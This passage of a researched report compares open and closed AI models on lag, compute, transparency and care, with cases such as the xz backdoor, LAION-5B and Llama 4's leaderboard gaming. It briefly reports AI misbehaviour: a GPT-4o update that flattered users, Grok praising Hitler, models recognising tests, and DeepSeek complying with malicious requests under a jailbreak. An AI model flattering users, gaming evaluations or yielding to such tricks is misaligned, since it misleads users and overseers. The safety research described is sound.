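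These comparisons include only closed models that have been released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate a delay of 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training it in mid-February. Counting from the end of training would add almost four months to a lag measured against Fable 5. Open developers also test their models before release, so the gap between the two groups' internal models is probably smaller than this longer lag, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure it.

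Even scores on a single index are hard to compare over time. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. In November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 47 for the same model and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two-point lead and the 18-point deficit can't be compared directly, because both the tests and the Claude model had changed. Raschka avoided the problem of changing tests by using an index that Artificial Analysis keeps on a common scale.

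### Whether the lag is shrinking

By yaroslavvb's measure, the lag has fallen since late 2024 from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 to between two and three and a half months. It also fell in AISI's cyberattack tests, but Epoch AI's average rose slightly. Raschka's figures for individual releases rise and fall: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Much of the apparent trend depends on which release a writer starts from.

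Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. But a similar forecast has already failed. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), written around the middle of the year, fitted a straight line to past lags on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, the lag was still 93 days by Raschka's measure.

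A closed developer can suddenly widen its lead by releasing a new kind of model. Others then work out what it did and catch up over the following months. A straight line drawn through those months will predict that open models will overtake closed ones, but the next closed release prevents it. Thezvi writes that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in a month than they used to. A four-month lag in 2026 may therefore mean a larger difference in ability than the same lag in 2024.

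### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

Four Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. DeepSeek's models share its name, Moonshot makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM. The strongest American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

All four companies are well funded compared with a volunteer project. DeepSeek reportedly closed a funding round of more than $7 billion, and Moonshot raised about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent back Moonshot, and Alibaba can pay for Qwen from its retail and cloud businesses. According to RedMonk, the Chinese government also supports all four through an $8 billion fund and other means.

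Chinese laboratories are still much smaller than their American rivals. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian also puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of American ones and says that researchers there have less freedom to try new ideas because chips are scarce.

According to Epoch AI's data, the companies used little compute to get close to the frontier. The compute figures are estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is the least certain.

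| Model | Release | Training compute | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148 |
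| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | – |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, and used about an eleventh of the compute. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, a model from three years earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro still used 20 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest of the main pooled runs.

Much of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the model are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so each token takes about a nineteenth of the compute it would in an ordinary model of the same size. The computer must still hold all 744 billion parameters in memory, which helps explain why these models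 are hard to run at home even though they take relatively little compute to train.

Moonshot has also changed how its models handle long documents. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once, and that Moonshot designed a new method called Kimi Delta Attention to make a model of that size affordable to run. Moonshot stores K3's weights at just over 4 bits each, the same kind of compression Gerganov used to fit LLaMA onto a laptop.

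Even cleverly designed models still need chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies had been renting them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. After American officials tightened the rules on renting, Z.ai reportedly postponed some releases. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly for this reason.

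Chinese chips are a possible alternative to Nvidia's. Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, and DeepSeek is moving its software to them. But Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do at most 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do at least 35 quadrillion. A company using Huawei's chips would need many more of them for the same training run.

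### Accusations of distillation

American officials and companies say that Chinese developers also save work by training on closed models' answers. The White House stepped up these accusations in late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, and hinted that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory alleging that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

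Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Mozilla's report describes the charge against Moonshot as "asserted, and unshown". American companies mostly complain that distillation breaks their terms of service rather than copyright law, because the legal status of a model's output and weights is uncertain. Companies also routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its small Gemma models from its larger Gemini models.

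American businesses opposed the proposed ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and its signatories included Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and 235 companies had joined by the end of that week. Many signatories sell chips or computing services, or build products on cheap models, so they had a commercial interest in keeping Chinese models available.

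Observers who accept that Moonshot distilled Claude doubt that distillation accounts for most of K3's ability. Thezvi said it clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation, and pointed to the model's great size. According to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the policy analyst Dean Ball also thought distillation could not explain K3's performance on its own.

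Claude Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Artificial Analysis published scores for Moonshot's K3 in mid-July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had time to use Fable's answers in the later stages of training, but hardly enough to use them in pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

Closed developers are now making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful material to copy. DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty as a result. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, the chip rules and these defences will both be plausible causes, and it will be hard to separate their effects.

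### Companies that stopped publishing their best weights

A company that releases weights can stop doing so, and several have. Meta, whose Llama models had been the best-known American open-weight family, released its first fully closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. City News Service reports that Meta's concerns included other laboratories using Llama's architecture without permission. Meta had earlier announced a very large Llama model, Behemoth, but never published its weights.

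Alibaba has kept its small models open and restricted its large ones. In 2025 it published the weights of Qwen models in many sizes but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* points out. In 2026 it released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source licence, but the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version limits commercial use. Its newer large model, Qwen 4, is available only through a service.

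Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best models, but it attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2. It has also told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may want more of the income it forgoes by offering free downloads.

The cost of training gives all these companies a reason to pull back from open models. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often have no clear way to recover the cost. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there had open weights, so heavy use does not necessarily bring in much money.

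Companies that earn their money from other products can release models more freely. Nvidia's open models encourage people to buy its chips, and IBM's help it sell software and consulting. OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 with its two gpt-oss models, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Companies are therefore still releasing open-weight models, but the supply depends on business plans that users do not control.

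If a company stops publishing its models, people can still use and fine-tune the last open one because they have already downloaded the weights, but it falls further behind with each new closed release. Volunteers would then be in the position they were in before the LLaMA leak, unless someone else paid for pretraining.

### Olmo, Apertus and Marin

Salaried teams at nonprofits and universities are the main alternative. Ai2 in Seattle makes Olmo. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre make Apertus. Marin, which began at Stanford University, plans and runs its experiments in public, so outsiders can see the failures as well as the finished model. All three teams' models are fully open. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases for its September report, and none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires.

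The largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and learned from about 6 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on about 36 trillion. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

- Olmo 3: 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Qwen3: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ai2 thus had about a sixth of the compute for a model of equal size, and about an eighth of what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. The funding gap is larger. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to an open-model project that Ai2 leads. DeepSeek's reported funding round was more than 45 times that amount.

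Some open models lag mainly for reasons other than compute. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50% more than DeepSeek-V3.2, yet Apertus was much weaker. Its training data covered more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI training. DeepSeek also did far more reinforcement learning after pretraining and used a mixture-of-experts design, which gave it more capability per operation.

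Nobody has used Epoch AI's and Raschka's methods for open-weight models to measure the lag of fully open ones. The available evidence shows that fully open models are further behind, but not by how much. In December 2025, Understanding AI judged that none of that year's American open models, including Ai2's, was as good as the best Chinese ones. The best Chinese models were months behind the closed frontier, so a fully open model's total lag is its lag behind them plus their lag behind the frontier.

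Lambert, who works on Olmo, puts open models in general further behind than most of the measurements do. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he wrote that they had always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. He found it remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets had kept the gap so stable.

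## Are open projects less sloppy?

Teams that publish their data and training records lag further behind than companies that publish only weights. Open projects are commonly expected to make up for some of this delay with more careful work. The earlier cases are mixed. BigScience rehearsed before it trained BLOOM, but EleutherAI's volunteers let their disks fill up, and outsiders reported hundreds of real security faults in OpenClaw.

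Counting reported faults can't settle the matter, because outsiders can search a public project more thoroughly:

reported faults = faults that exist × share of them that somebody finds and reports

Suppose outsiders report 60 of the 100 faults in an open program, while a company reports 30 of the 300 in its closed one. The open program then appears to have twice as many faults, although it has a third as many. Publishing a project reduces the number of faults only if somebody fixes them, or if developers take more care because they expect strangers to look at their work.

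### Coverity's scans

One way around this problem is to scan open and closed code with the same tool. Coverity, an American company, sells a program that reads source code and flags likely defects, such as memory that the code keeps using after releasing it. In 2006 it began scanning open-source projects for free, at first with the US Department of Homeland Security. It later compared the results with scans of its customers' code.

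| Year of the scans | Defects per 1,000 lines, open source | Defects per 1,000 lines, proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 2014 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The 2011 figures come from Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*, and the 2012 figures come from SecurityWeek. Coverity (2014) published the 2013 figures, which cover only C and C++. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published after the software company Synopsys bought Coverity, also covers Java and C#.

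Open code did better in three of the four years and tied in the other. Both kinds stayed below 1.0 defects per thousand lines, which the industry considers good. In 2012, though, proprietary code had fewer defects among programs of more than a million lines, and a year later open code had fewer at every size. Programmers probably did not change their habits that quickly, so the reversal may reflect which projects Coverity scanned.

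In *Coverity Scan 2012*, the engineer Jack Ganssle pointed out that Coverity ran these comparisons partly to win customers, and that they count only defects its tool can find. The open projects had signed up for the scans, and the proprietary code came from Coverity's customers. Both groups could fix whatever the tool flagged. Linux's developers used the tool to cut their average time to fix a new defect from 122 days to 6. The figures therefore compare two sets of fairly diligent developers, and typical programs of either kind may be worse.

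Open projects did worse on security, however. Synopsys looked at Java projects with at least one defect from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications. The open projects had 8.61 such defects per 100,000 lines of code and the commercial ones had 0.56, a 15-fold difference. Synopsys suggested this was because companies have to comply with security standards, while open-source developers mostly add features that people need. The comparison covers only 84 open and 86 commercial projects, and some were not web applications, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

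By 2017 the company had stopped comparing open and proprietary software. Llaguno (2017) called the distinction irrelevant in the *2017 Coverity Scan Report*, because up to 90% of the code in a commercial product can be open source. Any faults in that open-source code are also in the commercial product.

### Bugs in AI software

The same mixing happens in AI, where closed laboratories and volunteers both use open frameworks such as PyTorch, which Meta created, and TensorFlow, which Google created. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,716 posts on a programmers' help site and 500 bug fixes from GitHub involving five open frameworks. Mistakes in handling data and in program logic made up more than 48% of the bugs. Chen and colleagues (2023) classified 1,000 bugs inside four frameworks themselves, including PyTorch and TensorFlow.

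These studies show what goes wrong, but they can't show whether open AI code is worse, because researchers can't read closed laboratories' bug trackers. Companies occasionally describe their own faults. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three bugs in the systems that run Claude had made its answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's tests had not clearly caught the problem, and users' complaints prompted much of the investigation.

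AI bugs can be especially hard to notice because a faulty program may still produce a working model that is slightly worse than it should be. Stockfish's volunteers can catch some of these bugs with Fishtest, which measures changes in the engine's playing strength, but few language-model projects can measure quality as exactly.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Raymond's argument that many eyes make bugs shallow has two famous tests, both in free software that much of the internet depends on.

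Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic. One computer can check that its connection to another still works by sending a short message that includes its own length. OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back about 64,000 bytes from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the mistake until the spring of 2014.

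Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, then found the bug while examining OpenSSL's code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a tool that attacks programs with malformed messages. They were all paid specialists, and the bug had gone unnoticed in public code for two years. Coverity's scanner had also failed to detect it, and Llaguno reports that the company had to work out what to look for before the tool could find it.

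OpenSSL's co-founder Tim Hudson told Synopsys that reviewing a large body of code is unexciting and attracts little attention. The publicity made people realise how few resources the project had. Donations then paid for four full-time developers, and the Linux Foundation sponsored an audit that Hudson hoped would reach "the parts that the many eyeballs don't reach".

The xz backdoor was deliberate. XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who was unpaid. From 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably accomplices, complained that he was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing hidden code that would let its author run commands on many Linux machines through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely.

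Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should and used too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release. Most of the widely used versions of Linux had not yet adopted the infected code.

Freund's discovery is better evidence for openness than Heartbleed, but it was still lucky, because he wasn't reviewing the code when he noticed the problem. The attacker had disguised the harmful part as test files and included the script that activated it only in the packages people downloaded, not in the public code repository. Openness helped afterwards, because Freund could take the software apart and publish exactly what he found. It had also helped the attacker, since a stranger could earn control of an important program by doing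 free work for an exhausted volunteer.

Closed software is vulnerable to similar attacks. In 2020 hackers put a backdoor into updates for SolarWinds' network-management software, and as many as 18,000 customers received those updates. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor about nine months later, while investigating a breach of its own network. One case of each kind is too few to show whether attackers compromise open or closed software more often.

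### LAION-5B

Data faults can be more serious than bugs, and the most serious known case in open AI involved volunteers. LAION, a German nonprofit, grew out of an online group started by the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann and others who wanted to give everyone the kind of image data that large companies had. In March 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with captions. Stability AI's popular image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on part of it.

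The volunteers never looked at most of the pictures. They built the dataset roughly as follows:

1. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with a written description.
2. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each description matched its image, and discarded about 90% of the candidates.
3. They ran software that labelled images likely to be pornographic or otherwise unsafe, but left most of these in the list with the label attached.

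They had been warned about this approach in 2021, when Abeba Birhane and two colleagues examined a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He could not legally collect and inspect such images, so he used LAION's labels to select suspicious links and sent them to PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected cases, about one link in 1.8 million, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. He thought the true number was higher, because he had checked only part of the dataset and many links no longer worked.

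LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It had removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, so its staff did not have to view the images.

This was sloppy because it was avoidable. Child-protection organisations already kept such lists in 2022, and LAION used them once it had been embarrassed into doing so. A company that collected pictures as carelessly would have collected some of these images too, since they were already on the web. Openness allowed Thiel to find the fault, but it also made the fault more harmful, because LAION had published working links to illegal material, and people who had already downloaded the links could keep them.

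Outsiders know much less about closed datasets. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for AI training the previous year. Amazon said it removed them before training and that its deliberately broad search had also flagged many harmless images. The company ran a check that LAION had skipped, which is a point in favour of well-funded developers. Child-safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them enough about where the images came from. Outsiders cannot compare Amazon's rate of illegal images with LAION's because they don't know how many images Amazon examined.

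Most other companies disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. Eight revealed nothing about the size, languages or subjects of their training data and gave outsiders no access to it. Only IBM gave enough detail for researchers to reproduce its data.

### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

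A developer can also be careless, or even dishonest, in reporting how good a model is. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS started in 2023 and the company LMArena now owns, ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site converts the votes into scores similar to Elo ratings in chess.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The ranked model was a special version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which people could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving this version, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted,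 with frequent emoticons. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same weakness in human ratings in 2023, when raters mistook ChatGPT's style for ability.

LMArena then tested the downloadable version of Maverick. It ranked 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the problem went beyond the Arena. In an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests.

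Publishing weights doesn't make a company honest about its scores, as Meta was an open-weight developer at the time, but it makes dishonesty easier to detect. LMArena could test the downloadable model because Meta had released it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the Arena's rules favoured large companies more generally. They analysed two million contests between 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before Llama 4 came out, and Google ten in the first three months of the year. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

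Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than another. Each measured score is partly luck, and a developer who publishes only the highest of *N* scores will usually pick a lucky one:

E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*ᵢ]

The best of several scores is, on average, higher than any single score. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

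Choosing among versions that really differ helps more. Two candidates for another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. A 38-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-scoring version about 55% of the time, so a modest difference in appeal can move a model many places in the ranking.

Companies also receive the questions that visitors ask their models, and can train on them. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models received 8.9%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning set from zero to 70%, the resulting model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

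The lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its open-weight models appeared too rarely. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several claims and explained that the Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that the Arena publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Willison objected that this does not answer the main point, since a company can still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores. New votes after the release would gradually remove the effect of luck on the score, but the company would still benefit from having picked the version that Arena voters like best.

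### Test questions in the training data

A high score also means little if the test questions were in the model's training data. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in a test, remove the affected questions and recalculate the score. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar and colleagues searched several public datasets and found that some contained questions from well-known language tests, and that about half the entries in the English part of LAION-5B were duplicates. They could find these problems because the data was public.

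Someone who has only the weights can look for indirect signs that a model was trained on a test question, such as whether it assigns a much higher probability to the question's exact wording than to a paraphrase. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model, because its developer doesn't show them the probabilities. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues also point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that a closed service may include hidden instructions, filters and web searches as well as a model, and that its developer can change any of them. In one earlier study, scores for recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models.

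Developers could solve much of this by measuring the overlap themselves and publishing it. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, including the five that released their weights, did so adequately.

### What companies disclose

The Transparency Index, published in December 2025, is the best available comparison of documentation. The five companies with open weights averaged 50 out of 100, and the eight others averaged 35. That difference depends entirely on two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses.

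| Companies | Whole index | Facts about the training data | Risks and how they were tested | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs (open weights) | 81 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba (open weights) | 30 | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (closed) | 41 | 0% | 47% | 67% |
| Amazon, Writer, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI (closed) | 31 | 8% | 16% | 24% |

The three best-known open developers revealed a little more about their data than the leading closed laboratories and far less about safety. Developers that publish weights don't always explain their work, and those that do can soon stop. Meta published OPT's day-by-day logbook in 2022 but released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, partly because the index had become stricter.

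The scores measure what companies tell the public, so a careful but secretive company scores badly. Effort spent on the index itself also raises scores. Companies gained almost ten points on average after discussing their first results with the researchers. Wan and colleagues left out nonprofits and universities, so the index can't show how Ai2 or EleutherAI would compare. Ai2's Olmo ranks near the top of the European index described earlier, but that index gives more weight to openness than to safety testing.

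### Safety testing

Of the 13 companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Large laboratories have the staff for such work and reputations to protect. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Several companies added safeguards that year because they could not rule out, from their tests, that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. Most of these measures are voluntary, and testing is getting harder as models become able to recognise when they are being tested.

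The laboratories also make mistakes despite their tests. Google had promised governments that it would publish documentation for its models, but it released Gemini 2.5's late, and British lawmakers criticised the delay. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and none measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a change to its instructions. People noticed the GPT-4o and Grok failures because they appeared in the models' answers. A fault in a closed model's data or training code could go unnoticed outside the company for years.

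Direct tests suggest that some open-weight models have weaker safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to win, but the difference is large and fits the index, where DeepSeek said almost nothing about safety.

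An open-weight developer has more reason to test before release because it cannot recall a model. OpenAI could replace its flattering ChatGPT update for everyone, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them and train the safeguards away. Before releasing its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version was not dangerous enough to justify withholding the weights.

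EleutherAI tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Working with Britain's AI Security Institute, it filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, so the models had little dangerous knowledge to recover. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, though they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the request. EleutherAI published the models and described the filtering, so other researchers can try to get around the safeguards.

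## What sets the pace across the cases

The seven cases differ most in how much computing the open developers had and in whether the system they were copying kept improving.

| Case | Who paid | Compute against the rival's | Lag | Did the target stand still? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aicore and OpenCog | Donors, and a small company's customers in OpenCog's case | No rival | Neither reached its goal | There was no working system to copy |
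| Leela Chess Zero | Volunteers, who lent their computers | More training games than AlphaZero, over a much longer time | About 18 months | Yes |
| EleutherAI and BigScience | Google and CoreWeave; the French government | A sixth of GPT-3's for GPT-NeoX-20B, 1.2 times for BLOOM | EleutherAI never caught up; BigScience took 25 months | No |
| Chatbots built on LLaMA | Universities and small teams, after Meta paid for pretraining | 0.03% of the base model's GPU time for Alpaca | Four months for ChatGPT's style, longer for its ability | No |
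| Pooled training | Companies, donors and a token network | About a thousandth | 32 months for Covenant-72B | No |
| OpenClaw | Its founder, later OpenAI and other donors | None, because it runs on companies' models | Companies followed two to nine months later | The companies were the ones catching up |
| Open-weight companies | Investors and parent companies | About an eleventh of GPT-5's for Kimi K2.5 | Three to seven months | No |

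Among the teams that pretrained their own language models, well-funded companies had the shortest lags. Compute doesn't fully explain the difference, since BLOOM used more of it than GPT-3 but came out 25 months later. BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, began only in 2021 and then spent about ten months preparing.

### What frontier training costs

In 2019 a follower could reproduce a leading model with very little money. Huang describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language models, reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2 within six months of its announcement, using about $50,000 worth of computing donated by Google. Google had commercial reasons to help such projects, because people who write code for its TPUs tend to keep using them and the finished models are good publicity. The same reasons may explain its later support for EleutherAI.

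Training GPT-2 took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly mostly because chips improve, delivering 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had estimated that costs were growing two- to threefold a year and projected that the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

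The final training run accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Over roughly comparable 12-month periods, the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million on research computing.

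Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2's project $152 million over five years. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would cover about a day and a half of its spending, although Anthropic's figure includes running Claude for customers.

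### Who holds the computers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading laboratories had in use that December, measured in Nvidia H100 chips:

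- OpenAI: 1.7 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

The leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Plenty of chips are therefore outside these laboratories, but that may not last. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and their total kept growing a third faster than the world's each year, they would hold around 80% within five years. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026, which hurts small teams that rent.

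### How long a follower needs

A follower can match an old model without matching its budget, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose a laboratory's model took compute *C* and a follower has compute *F*. The follower's compute grows *b*-fold a year, and the compute needed to match the model shrinks *a*-fold a year. After *t* years the follower has *F* × *b*ᵗ and needs *C* ÷ *a*ᵗ. The two are equal when (*ab*)ᵗ = *C*/*F*, so:

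*t* = ln(*C*/*F*) / ln(*ab*)

If Grok 4 represents the laboratory's model and Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, represents the follower's, the ratio *C*/*F* is about 1,040. A follower that spends the same amount every year still increases its compute 1.49-fold a year, because chips improve.

The value of *a* is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6 times a year. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, and cautions that most estimates rest on few data points and leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks specifically at how fast followers catch up and forecasts about 20 times over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200.

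| Yearly saving from better methods (*a*) | Time for the follower to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.4 years |
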